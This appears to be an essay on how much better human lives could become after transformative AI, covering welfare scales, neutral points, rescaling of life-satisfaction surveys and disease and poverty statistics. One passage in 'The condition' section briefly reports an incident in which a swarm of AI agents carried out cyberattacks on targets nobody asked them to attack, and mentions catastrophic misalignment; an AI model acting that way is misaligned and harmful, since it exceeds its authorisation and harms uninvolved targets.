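# How good could human life become after transformative AI? Estimating the lower and upper bounds

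## What is being estimated

Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. If advanced artificial intelligence (AI) arrives and things go well, how much better could human lives be than they are now? Nobody can answer with a single figure, so it is more realistic to look for a lower bound, the level of welfare that people could reach on fairly cautious assumptions, and an upper bound, the level that no human life could exceed.

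Answers to how good life could become after transformative AI range between two extremes. At the modest end, diseases have cures, machines do the dull work, nobody is poor, and people otherwise live much as they do today. At the other end, people's lives are so much better than any yet lived that these improvements would be only a small part of the gain.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that people who try to picture utopia might well imagine a fairly modest one, a society like the present one without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of what people already want. In one essay of that series, he and Fin Moorhouse describe such a world, which they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy, live on Earth or beyond it and are free to do almost anything that does not harm others. They bargain instead of going to war,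 and nature has recovered. Yet MacAskill thinks the gap between today's world and this one might be very small compared with the gap between this one and the best futures humanity could achieve.

### Transformative AI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Luke Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller. To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human empowerment and wellbeing across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the first industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

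Writers still use the term "transformative AI" loosely. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) found that some apply it to changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others only to changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. The larger sense is the one that matters for welfare, because high estimates of how good life could become are hardly plausible without a change of that size.

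The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effects, whereas "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" describe what a system can do. Roughly, AGI matches people across most mental work, and superintelligence far surpasses them. The entry *Transformative AI* on the forum LessWrong draws this contrast, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also treats transformative AI as a concept about social change. A definition based on effects can be hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists examples from Holden Karnofsky, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs or makes major contributions to science and engineering, but notes that it is far from obvious when such advances would amount to a new industrial revolution. This vagueness does limited harm to an estimate of welfare, because those two examples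 already cover what the modest answer needs, namely machines that do unpleasant work and research that cures diseases. However, the definition specifies only the size of the change, and a transition as large as the industrial revolution could also make human lives much worse.

The question is more pressing in 2026 than it was when the term "transformative AI" was new. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI "could dramatically raise the quality of human life" and could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also calls for slowing down to give safety work time to catch up. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. If he is even roughly right about the pace,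 the lives in question include those of most people alive today.

In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), Stephen Cave, who directs a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that a society facing transformation by AGI has to decide which transformations it wants. It is hard to make that choice without some idea of what is possible.

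Neither statement is much evidence about how large the gain would be. Amodei sells the technology, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he conceded that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about its benefits. He also wrote that most people underestimate both how radical the upside could be and how bad the risks could be. He may be right, but the claim needs an argument that does not rely on the word of someone building the technology.

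### Three levels that are easy to confuse

A claim about how good life could get may refer to any of three levels of welfare, and much apparent disagreement comes from confusing them.

The **lower bound** is how good life could become, on modest assumptions, if things go well. It assumes only changes that a cautious reader would accept, such as effective treatment for illness or relief from work that people dislike. It is a minimum for what people could attain, and the actual future could still be far worse.

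The **demonstrated level** is the highest welfare that any human has experienced. No one knows exactly how high it is, since no one has measured every life, but it is a fact about the past, so estimating it doesn't require a forecast.

The **upper bound** is the level that no human life, however altered, could exceed. Altered lives include those with repaired bodies, changed brains and spans of many centuries, so long as they still count as human lives. Nobody has observed the upper bound or could recognise it by observation alone.

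Logic connects the last two. Whatever has happened is possible, so the upper bound is at least as high as the demonstrated level. In symbols, with *U* for the upper bound and *D* for the demonstrated level:

*U* ≥ *D*

The best human experiences therefore show that the upper bound, *U*, is at least *D*. To conclude that *U* equals *D*, one would also have to assume that nobody could ever do better than the best so far. The same is true of sporting records. In 1953, the record for the mile was just over four minutes and one second. This showed that a human could run a mile in that time, but not whether anyone could run it faster. Roger Bannister ran it faster the next year.

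The upper bound is at least as high as the best life anyone has lived. An extraordinarily good life can raise that minimum, while mediocre lives don't affect it, however many there are. Arguing for a lower estimate of the upper bound therefore requires a reason to expect a limit, for instance that brains cannot sustain more intense happiness, that physics rules out some improvements, or that beyond some point nothing further would be good for a person. Placing the bound well above the best life so far also requires an argument, and a common one extrapolates from the direction in which people's best moments seem to point.

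"Highest welfare" can refer to an hour or to a whole life, and a careful estimate separates the levels demonstrated for each. The most impressive evidence usually concerns an hour or a day. Someone's best hour shows that an hour of human life can be that good, but it doesn't show that a whole life could be made of such hours. The hour may have been so good partly because it contrasted with the hours around it, or it may have used up something that takes weeks to restore.

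MacAskill and Moorhouse use a related term, "best feasible future", for what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities as they judge them. The upper bound could be well above anything in a best feasible future, because it doesn't depend on how likely an outcome is.

### Quality, length and number

If *N* people each live *T* years, and the average quality of a year is *q*, then on the simplest accounting their total welfare is *N* × *T* × *q*. The question here is only about *q*. Writers on the long-term future often have good reasons to care about the whole product, so a reader who wants to judge their figures has to separate its three factors.

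In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive. His model has separate terms for quality of life and mortality, so their effects are easy to distinguish. He assumes that people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which would give them an expected 1,400 years or so. In one version of the model, he also supposes that life after AGI is twice as good as life before it. Together, these assumptions raise a person's expected future welfare about seventyfold, with a factor of 35 from longer life and a factor of 2 from higher quality. Bostrom assumes the factor of 2, rather than deriving it, to see how it would affect the timing.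 He calls it plausible that the life to be gained would be of "immensely higher quality", but the model provides no independent support for that.

MacAskill believes that a future in which humanity survives would probably achieve less than 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible futures. His measure covers the whole future, including how many beings exist and how society treats digital minds, if there are any, so it doesn't imply that a human life could become ten times better. He and Moorhouse write that a future of flourishing across the galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as one confined to the solar system, but individual lives in it would not have to be any better. On some views in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, the best future might contain vast numbers of beings whose individual welfare is comparatively low.

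Length can still affect quality, because a person with centuries ahead may attempt things that a person with forty years would not. An estimate of *q* should include that effect but not the extra years themselves.

### The condition

All the bounds depend on the assumptions that people avoid catastrophe during the transition, that AI systems do what people intend, and that the benefits reach people in general. These are demanding assumptions, and worse outcomes are possible, including human extinction. Bostrom favours building superintelligence fairly soon on many settings of his model, but he writes that it introduces unprecedented risks, including catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers never intended. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power" but finds it deeply unclear whether human institutions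 are mature enough to wield it. In his later call for a slowdown, he cites an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

The estimate is conditional on a good outcome, so it does not depend on how likely that outcome is. Two people who put the chance at 10 per cent and 90 per cent can agree entirely on how good life would be in the good case. The probability matters later, when weighing the potential benefits against the risks.

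The estimate depends on what "goes well" means. If it means that humanity reaches the best future available, the estimate is high by definition and uninformative. If it means only that humanity survives, the condition is too weak, because a rich society can survive and still distribute its gains badly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei fears an economy stuck with extremely fast growth and extreme inequality, where the hard task is to let everyone share in the benefits. He adds that people who lose their work will need income, but that their need for meaning, purpose and agency is ultimately more important.

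Wealth also doesn't guarantee welfare, even when it does reach people. Richard Hanania quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper in *Humans Were Never in Control*. She complains that futurists describe a world where economic output rises a hundredfold or a thousandfold, yet most people don't have much to look forward to. The complaint annoyed Hanania. Whoever is right, Piper's reaction is a useful warning against treating a forecast of output as a forecast of how well lives will go.

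### Three theories of welfare

Any claim that one life is better than another relies on some view of what makes a life go well. Philosophers mostly defend one of three views.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well for a person only to the extent that it contains pleasant experience, from the comfort of a warm bed to the joy of seeing a friend again, and badly only to the extent that it contains unpleasant experience.

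According to desire-satisfaction theories, a person's life goes well when they get what they want. A novelist who wants above all to finish a book may be better off finishing it, even if the last year of writing is miserable. Defenders of these theories disagree about whether all desires count or only those the person would keep after learning the facts and thinking them over.

According to objective-list theories, several things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. These usually include knowledge, friendship and achievement. They generally include pleasure too, so proponents of these theories disagree with hedonists about whether anything else belongs on the list.

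For most practical purposes today, the choice among these theories makes little difference. If a woman with severe chronic pain is cured, she is better off on every theory, because her experience improves, she gets something she badly wanted, and she has more energy for her friends and her work. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this agreement is an accident of present circumstances, in which money, health and education help people on every theory. A civilisation able to redesign minds could produce beings in permanent bliss who know nothing and have no friends, or beings who get everything they want and feel very little. How good those lives were would depend heavily on the theory used, so the choice matters far more for the upper bound than for the lower.

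### The order of work

An estimate needs a scale and a zero point, since "twice as good" has no meaning until we define what counts as neither good nor bad. We can then estimate the minimum gain, which comes from removing suffering and drudgery, and check how much of it would last once people got used to it. For the upper bound, we can extrapolate from the best experiences people have had, up to the limits set by biology and physics. We then need to test the result against each of the three theories of welfare, because a figure that only a hedonist could accept is weaker than one that holds under all three. We also need to correct for the difficulty of imagining a world much better than our own. Only then can we use the bounds to decide how much risk from AI is worth taking, and how long it is worth waiting to reduce that risk.

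## Choosing a scale and a zero point

Social scientists and health economists use numerical scales to measure how well people's lives go. These scales mostly serve to compare people alive today or to decide which treatments deserve public money, and they work well enough for that. They are much less suited to lives far better than any on record, because most of them have a maximum score.

### What each scale can express

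The most familiar scale is life satisfaction. Interviewers ask people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, from 0 ("extremely dissatisfied") to 10 ("extremely satisfied"). In a close variant, the Cantril ladder, the top rung stands for "the best possible life for you" and the bottom rung for the worst. Economists often multiply points by years, so that one extra point for one person for one year is one WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. These questions are cheap to ask and let each person decide what matters in their own life. But how people judge their life as a whole may differ from how they feel day to day, and their answers can't go above 10.

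People also disagree about what a 10 means. For *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* (2023), Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues asked 128 people in the UK how they interpreted it. About 34 per cent took it to mean the most satisfied any human could be, and 42 per cent the most satisfied they personally could become. If 10 means the personal maximum, two people can both answer 10 even though one is far better off, and someone whose prospects suddenly improve may have to rate their present life lower.

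With hour-by-hour ratings, people don't have to judge their lives as a whole. Researchers ask them how they feel at random moments, or how they felt during each episode of the previous day. Adding the ratings across hours gives a total that reflects both the intensity and the duration of feelings. A scale that runs from unpleasant to pleasant also has an obvious zero point. The method suits hedonists best, since it misses anything that is good for a person without being felt. A commenter on *What is a neutral life like?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also points out that researchers rarely sample people who are dying, or who are suffering but too ill to answer, so the averages are likely to be too high.

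A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health, where full health is 1 and death is 0. One way to find the weight for an illness is a time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health would be just as good as ten years with the illness. If they say nine, the weight is 0.9. The weight can fall below 0 if they regard a condition as worse than death, but it can't rise above 1 because full health is the best possible state of health.

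This cap has a large effect on any estimate of how good life could become. A person at 0.9 QALYs a year can gain at most 0.1, and since 1 ÷ 0.9 is about 1.11, her life can improve by at most 11 per cent. Suppose doctors cure her, machines take over her dullest work, and she then discovers a capacity for joy that nobody has today. She still scores 1. The same happens on any scale with a top. If *M* is the top, *x* the person's present score and *N* the neutral point, where life is neither good nor bad for her, the largest ratio that the scale can record is

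(*M* − *N*) ÷ (*x* − *N*)

On a life satisfaction scale that stops at 10, with a neutral point of 0, someone at 7 can reach at most 10 ÷ 7, or about 1.43 times her present welfare. This 43 per cent limit comes from the questionnaire's maximum score, so it isn't evidence of how much better human life could get. QALYs can't supply an upper bound either, but they are still a reasonable way to estimate what cures for today's illnesses would add.

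Economists sometimes use consumption equivalents instead. They ask what change in income a person would find as good as some other change, such as cleaner air or ten more healthy years. Income has no upper limit, so the scale seems to have none either, but doubling income does not double welfare. On a common assumption, welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. Suppose that life is neutral at £1,000 a year and that someone lives on £30,000, which is 30 times the neutral level. To double her welfare, she would need 30 × 30 = 900 times the neutral level, or £900,000. If life is neutral at £5,000, she would need only £180,000. The answer depends heavily on the shape of the assumed curve and on its zero point. If the curve levels off, some improvements could be better than any amount of money, and so have no consumption equivalent.

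### Where life is neither good nor bad

Suppose that someone's life satisfaction rises from 5.5 to 8. The gain is 2.5 points wherever the neutral point lies. The ratio, though, depends on how far each score is above neutral:

- If neutral is 0, welfare goes from 5.5 to 8, and the ratio is 1.45.
- If neutral is 2, it goes from 3.5 to 6, and the ratio is 1.71.
- If neutral is 5, it goes from 0.5 to 3, and the ratio is 6.

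With the same two answers, the woman is either 45 per cent better off or six times as well off, depending on which point on the scale counts as neutral. If neutral were 6, her first answer would be below it, and no ratio would make sense.

Both ends of this range have problems. Dupret and Plant (2026) explain in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* that 5 is the natural choice because someone in the middle of the scale is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. But a substantial number of people answer below 5, and a neutral point of 5 would imply that extending their lives was bad for them. If neutral is 0, even a life of constant agony could not be bad, because the scale has no negative scores. A number in between avoids both problems but has little theory behind it. The choice also affects decisions about saving lives, since thirty more years at 7 are worth 60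 WELLBYs if neutral is 5 and 150 if it is 2.

One response is to ask people. Dupret and Plant collected eight survey estimates, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 where necessary. The last column of the table applies each estimate to the rise from 5.5 to 8.

| What the researchers asked | Sample | Neutral point | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point at which life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 | 1.5 |
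| Level at which your life would stop being worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 | 1.6 |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 | 1.7 |
| Choices between policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 | 1.8 |
| Level at which you would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 | 1.8 |
| Choices between policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 | 1.8 |
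| Level at which you are as satisfied as dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 | 13.5 |
| Lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 | none |

The simple average is 2.82, which would make the ratio about 1.9. This average isn't very meaningful, because the questions are so different. Most of those about death or non-existence got answers below 3, while the one about a balance of satisfaction and dissatisfaction got an answer near the middle of the scale. Several of the samples are also tiny. The UK Treasury's guidance cites the estimate of 2, which comes from a sample of 75 people in a paper that Dupret and Plant say is not available anywhere.

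Samuelsson and colleagues asked the same group two of these questions in a pilot survey. When asked to imagine being just as satisfied as dissatisfied, 69.5 per cent chose 5. When asked at what level life would cease to be worth living, 48 per cent chose 0 and another 21.5 per cent chose 1. Perhaps these people care more about happiness than satisfaction, and expect to enjoy parts of a life they are dissatisfied with. They may also have felt that it is wrong to call any life not worth living, or pictured a bad period instead of a permanent state. An earlier trial with 24 people produced so many nonsensical answers that the researchers simplified the survey.

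A low answer to the question about death is therefore poor evidence that life at 2 or 3 is good for the person living it. But it would be rash to overrule people who say their lives are worth living. Dupret and Plant suggest that the neutral point may depend on the theory of wellbeing. If happiness is what matters, the zero belongs where a person is neither happy nor unhappy. If a person's own judgement of their life is what matters, perhaps it is up to them where the zero goes. Dupret and Plant recommend showing how results change with the neutral point, and readers have reason to distrust any ratio based on life satisfaction that is reported without this check.

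### When "twice as good" has a meaning

To say that one life is twice as good as another, we need a welfare scale with a true zero, the neutral point, and equal units, so that a step from 4 to 5 is as large an improvement as a step from 8 to 9. Length has a true zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit set their zeros by convention, so a day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

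Unequal units can distort a ratio as badly as a misplaced zero. Suppose someone rises from 6 to 8 on a scale with a neutral point of 5. If all the steps are equal, she goes from 1 unit above neutral to 3 and is three times as well off. If the steps from 6 to 7 and from 7 to 8 are each twice as large as the step from 5 to 6, she goes from 1 unit to 5 and is five times as well off. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) explains that we do not know what mathematical function relates the numbers people report to the underlying quantity.

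Some indirect evidence suggests that the steps are roughly equal. In the UK pilot, 56 per cent of respondents said they used the scale that way. Their ratings of things with a known size, such as the width of an angle, also followed a nearly straight line except at the very top and bottom. Their ratings of height were roughly even, with scores of 0, 5 and 10 corresponding to averages of about 138, 169 and 197 centimetres. Their ratings of income were uneven. The same scores corresponded to about £12,000, £33,000 and £177,000, so the upper half of the scale covered about seven times as much money as the lower half.

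*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022) found a roughly linear relationship between the feelings that about 700,000 people reported and what they later did. *A Happy Probability* (2024) reviewed the evidence and concluded that any departures from equal and comparable units are too small to change many practical conclusions. By contrast, *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) reached a less favourable conclusion from long interviews with 100 people about how they arrive at their answers. Assuming equal steps seems tolerable for small changes in ordinary lives. But all this evidence comes from people living today, so it cannot establish how far above a present-day 10 a much better life would be.

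Choices between gambles offer a way round the problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use them to compare whole futures. They count a near-best future as more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and early extinction is better than the other future for certain. The same idea works for a single life. Life A is more than twice as good as life B if an even chance of A or a neutral outcome is preferable to B for certain. With the neutral outcome at 0, the expected value of the gamble is half the value of A:

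½ × *u*(A) + ½ × 0 > *u*(B), so *u*(A) > 2 × *u*(B)

More generally, if the gamble and the certain life are equally good when the probability of A is *p*, then A is 1 ÷ *p* times as good as B. If that probability is 10 per cent, for example, A is ten times as good. This scale has no upper limit, and the choice itself defines its zero and units.

Under this definition, anyone who thinks life could be a hundred times as good as it is now should prefer a one-in-fifty chance of that life, with a neutral life otherwise, to their present life for certain. Most people would probably refuse, perhaps because they don't believe in the hundredfold improvement, can't picture it well enough to want it, or dislike risk. Someone who insists on a 70 per cent chance of A would, by the formula, regard A as only 1.43 times as good as B, but she may think A would feel twice as good and just hate to gamble. Economists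 often include that caution in the measure of value, while others would keep it separate, and the size of the ratio depends on who is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable moral views do not allow quantitative comparisons, although they think a wide variety do.

Asking people to choose between lives of different lengths avoids the gamble. If one year of life A is as good as ten years of life B, then A is ten times as good per year. This is the time trade-off again, but the unit is a year of ordinary present life instead of a year in full health, so values are no longer capped at 1. The method assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years. People may have good reasons to choose in ways that break this assumption, such as wanting to see their children grow up or to finish a long project. These reasons, fear of death and dislike of risk all matter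 less when the choice is between periods of a few hours.

### Whether people change how they use the scale

Even if each step on the scale represents an equal difference in life satisfaction today, people may mean something different by a 10 as the world improves. Average reported life satisfaction has stayed roughly flat in many countries through decades of economic growth, a puzzle called the Easterlin paradox. People may have grown used to their gains and feel no better, or they may feel better but rate their lives more strictly, which economists call rescaling.

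Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe two forms of rescaling. If *h* is a person's underlying satisfaction in units of the original scale, her reported score is

(*h* − *k*) ÷ *d*

where *k* is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up and *d* is how much the scale has stretched. At first *k* is 0 and *d* is 1, so someone with an underlying satisfaction of 8 reports an 8. If the whole scale shifts up by two points, she reports a 6 although she feels exactly the same. If instead the scale stretches by a tenth, she reports about 7.3.

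Prati and Senik estimated the change by comparing how people rated their lives at the time with how people later rated the same period. In 1959, Americans rated their lives 6.58 on average. In 1964, a new sample gave their lives of five years earlier an average rating of 5.92. If they remembered correctly, the same level of satisfaction received a lower rating in 1964 than in 1959. Prati and Senik linked such comparisons up to 2008. If the bottom of the scale stayed fixed and only the top moved, the average American in 2008 was at 17.2 on the 1959 scale. If the whole scale shifted, satisfaction roughly doubled.

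Their method can also find a hidden decline. Ukrainians reported about the same satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but the stretching version of the correction turned this into a fall of almost two points. The researchers also asked roughly 1,600 Americans directly whether their idea of the best possible life had changed over five years. 42 per cent said it had risen, 38 per cent said it had not changed and 20 per cent said it had fallen.

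Memory is the weak point of this method. *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (Prati and Senik, 2020), an earlier study of more than 50,000 Europeans by the same two economists, found that people tend to understate how happy they used to be. This would create a gap between old answers and later memories even if nobody had changed how they use the scale. In their 2026 paper, the economists therefore subtract a memory error of 0.12 points, which they estimated by asking Americans to recall how they had rated their lives two weeks earlier. They assume the error is the same over five years, but report that satisfaction still clearly rises if it is five times as large. They also say that both their figures and the unadjusted ones rest on "implausibly extreme assumptions", and that the truth probably lies between them.

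*Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) tested for stretching without relying on memory. Losing a job presumably hurts about as much as it did thirty years ago, so if people now fit a wider range of lives onto the same 0-to-10 scale, job loss should lower their scores by fewer points. Harrison examined five life events in a German survey with about 650,000 observations from 1991 to 2022, and found that their average effect on reported satisfaction fell by about 35 per cent. If the true effects stayed the same and the bottom of the scale did not move, a score of about 7 today would be roughly 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

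However, a stretched scale should shrink the effect of every event by the same proportion. The effect of unemployment fell by about half, and the effect of moving in with a partner also fell, but the effects of separation and the death of a partner showed no clear decline. Harrison reasonably replies that his estimates for bereavement are too imprecise to rule out a fall. But unemployment may really hurt less than it did, and he accepts that he can't exclude explanations of that kind.

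Harrison has also published evidence on the other side, in *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*. He argued that if people were becoming happier but rating themselves more strictly, low scores should become worse at predicting drastic decisions such as leaving a job or a relationship. The link between low scores and these decisions stayed constant or grew slightly stronger. But a commenter showed that stretching could strengthen the link. If each reported point comes to cover twice as much satisfaction, a one-point drop means a larger loss of satisfaction than before, and should go with a larger rise in the chance of divorce. Harrison concluded that the result was weak evidence against a shift in the scale, but not against stretching.

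Some stretching seems likely, although its size is very uncertain, so reported satisfaction is a poor guide to whether lives have greatly improved. If people after transformative AI still rated their lives 7 out of 10, their lives might be much better than ours. But the unchanged score wouldn't be evidence of that, because people who had simply grown used to better conditions would give the same answer.

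### A person for the arithmetic

These problems are easier to keep in view with one illustrative person. She is awake for 16 hours a day. Thirteen of those hours are ordinarily good, and each counts as +1. The other three are unpleasant, perhaps because of a tedious commute or a sore back, and each counts as −1. Her daily total is

13 × (+1) + 3 × (−1) = +10

These numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. They are not a survey average, and many people have much better or much worse days.

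An hour scores zero if she would be just as happy to sleep through it without dreaming, ignoring its later effects. An ordinarily good hour scores +1. An hour at −1 is bad enough that she would only just accept it in return for one extra ordinarily good hour. An hour at +5 is worth as much to her as five ordinarily good hours. In terms of gambles, a one-in-five chance of that hour, with a neutral hour otherwise, is as good to her as one ordinarily good hour for certain. The scale has no maximum, so choosing it does not assume a limit on how good an hour can get.

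Her quality ratio is her daily total after transformative AI divided by her current daily total of +10. If her days became worth +20, the ratio would be 2. Adding up hours this way leaves out their order, and some goods, such as a long friendship, don't divide neatly into hours.

The zero point matters here as much as it does for life satisfaction. Suppose a truly neutral hour is half a unit better than she thought. Her good hours are then worth +0.5 each and her unpleasant ones −1.5, so her daily total falls from 10 to 2, and the total for the improved day falls from 20 to 12. The gain is still 10 units, but the ratio rises from 2 to 6. It is therefore safer to report the gain in units alongside any ratio, especially for someone whose present life is close to neutral.

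## Estimating the minimum gain from removing suffering and drudgery

The most cautious way to estimate a lower bound is to keep the present world and remove only what almost everyone agrees is bad. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky starts with a world exactly like ours, except that cancer does not exist. People there still suffer, struggle and die, but it is hard to argue that they would be worse off than we are. He then invites readers to remove anything else they consider unambiguously bad, such as other diseases, hunger, racism, sexism and violence (except when it is consensual, as in martial arts).

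Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, calls the result the "maximally conservative" utopia and admits that it isn't inspiring. That hardly matters for a lower bound, so long as people agree on the items in it. In his survey on fictional utopias, items such as "no one goes hungry" scored higher than any full description of an ideal world.

To turn such a list into an estimate, we need to know how many hours a harm takes up, how bad those hours are, and what would fill them instead. If *h* is the number of hours a day, *b* the value of each hour now and *r* the value of whatever replaces it, the daily gain is

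*h* × (*r* − *b*)

Replacing an hour of back pain, rated −1, with an ordinarily good hour, rated +1, adds 1 × (1 − (−1)) = 2 units to the day. Published statistics rarely include all three numbers: the duration, the rating before and the rating after. Most count people or years, so they show where the large gains probably are, but not how large they are.

### Illness, pain and depression

The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) estimates how much healthy life people lose to illness and injury in 204 countries and territories. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) puts the world's loss in 2023 at 2.80 billion years. Early death accounted for 1.81 billion of these. The other 990 million were years lived with disability, which the researchers calculate by multiplying the number of people with a condition by a weight for its severity.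 The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, the reverse of a QALY weight. If 100 people spend a year with a condition that has a weight of 0.2, they lose 20 healthy years in total.

Only the 990 million directly affect the quality of a year, since the rest concern how long people live. Divided among roughly 8.1 billion people, the 990 million come to about 0.12 each, so curing everything would raise average health from about 0.88 to 1, an improvement of 14 per cent. The uncertainty range for the 990 million is 756 million to 1.28 billion, which puts the improvement between 10 and 19 per cent.

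Separating quality from length also changes which diseases look most important.

| Condition | Healthy years lost in 2023 (millions) | Part lived with disability (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 193 | 10.0 |
| Stroke | 157 | 16.7 |
| Low back pain | 70.4 | 70.4 |
| Depressive disorders | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| Anxiety disorders | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| Headache disorders | 45.5 | 45.5 |

Heart disease causes a far greater loss of healthy life than back pain, but nearly all of that loss comes from early death, and back pain causes seven times as much disability. No single type of cancer is among the 25 largest causes of disability, so Karnofsky's first step would save many lives but would probably improve the average year of life less than a cure for back pain or depression. Counting fear of cancer and grief for those who die of it would narrow the difference, but the GBD total leaves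 out grief.

Recent progress in health has mostly made lives longer. Between 2010 and 2023, after adjusting for age, the rate of years lost to early death fell by 18.7 per cent, while the rate of years lived with disability barely changed. The rate for depressive disorders rose by about 26 per cent and for anxiety disorders by about 63 per cent, though both figures have wide uncertainty ranges. If AI only sped up this kind of progress, people would live longer without feeling much better from day to day. A large gain in quality of life would require progress against conditions that medicine still treats poorly.

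Health is also only part of welfare. A man with moderate hearing loss may enjoy most of his day, while a man with severe depression may enjoy almost none of it. Disability weights measure only lost health, so the average loss of 12 per cent doesn't mean that people lose 12 per cent of their welfare.

Many people have several conditions at once, and adding up the weights would overstate their loss. Suppose a man has back pain with a weight of 0.3 and depression with a weight of 0.4. Adding the weights gives a loss of 0.7. The GBD study instead multiplies the shares of health that each condition leaves. The back pain leaves him with 0.7 of full health and the depression leaves 0.6 of that, which is 0.42, so his loss is 0.58. The benefit of curing one condition therefore depends on which others the patient has. Curing only this man's back pain would reduce his loss from 0.58 to 0.40, a gain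 of 0.18 rather than 0.3.

### Poverty, hunger and violence

The World Bank's *Poverty* page estimates that 811 million people live on less than $3 a day in 2026, down from about 2.3 billion in 1990. The United Nations' *No poverty* gives 826 million for 2026. Either figure is about one person in ten.

Moving the poverty line changes the count far more than the difference between those two estimates. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that the World Bank's estimate of extreme poverty rose by 125 million people in June 2025, when the Bank raised the line from $2.15 to $3 a day, although the world had not become poorer. At a line of $8.30 a day, which suits upper-middle-income countries better, the World Bank's *Poverty and Inequality Update Fall 2025* (2025) counts 3.7 billion poor people. "Ending poverty" could therefore mean a modest rise in income for a tenth of humanity or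 a larger one for almost half of it.

Health statistics capture only part of the harm from hunger and violence. According to the Global Burden of Disease study, the world lost 14.1 million years of healthy life to protein-energy malnutrition in 2023, another 39.3 million to iron deficiency and 30.2 million to violence between people. Each of these losses is smaller than the loss from back pain, which is a reason to suspect that the figures leave out a lot. A mother who skips meals so that her children can eat may never become clinically malnourished, and a woman who stays indoors after dark because her street is dangerous has no injury to record. Hunger and fear make their days worse, but these figures don't include that.

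The 2.80 billion lost years already include those lost to malnutrition and violence, so adding these separately would count them twice. The total also includes the 1.27 billion years that the GBD study attributes to 88 risk factors, including high blood pressure, air pollution and smoking.

Poverty overlaps with illness in the same way. Someone living on $2.50 a day who has malaria and depression appears in the poverty count and in two disease totals. Adding separate estimates of the gains from ending poverty, curing malaria and treating depression is therefore likely to count the same improvement in that person's life three times. Counting hours avoids this problem, because an hour in which someone is hungry, feverish and worried is counted only once.

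### Unpleasant hours and unwanted work

Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, proposed a measure of this kind, the U-index, which is the share of time that people spend in an unpleasant state. People rate their feelings in each episode of the previous day, and an episode counts as unpleasant if the strongest feeling in it is negative. If someone's strongest feeling is frustration for two of her sixteen waking hours and pain for another, her U-index is 3 ÷ 16, or about 19 per cent. The illustrative person has the same U-index if her unpleasant hours meet that definition.

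The U-index doesn't require people to use a rating scale in the same way, because it depends only on which feeling each person rates highest within an episode. It therefore works even if one person gives high ratings to everything and another gives low ratings to everything. However, the index ignores intensity, so an hour of mild boredom and an hour of kidney stone pain count the same, as long as the strongest feeling in each is negative. An hour can also count as unpleasant and still be worth having, such as the last hour of a hard climb.

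The results also depend on who keeps the diaries. The World Database of Happiness entry *Kahneman & Krueger (2006)* describes a non-random sample of 909 employed American women. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues used a representative sample of about 4,000 Americans in *National Time Accounting* (2009), but even that sample does not represent people living on $3 a day. In their *Rejoinder* (2009) to critics, the same researchers stressed that they had not tried to measure every aspect of wellbeing.

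Diaries like these are the right kind of evidence about drudgery because they record what people do and how they feel while doing it. Krueger and colleagues report a higher U-index for paid work and housework than for socialising. But the average for paid work combines a surgeon's best hour with a warehouse packer's worst, and even a dull job usually has some good hours, so the result doesn't show that work is bad for people and free time is good.

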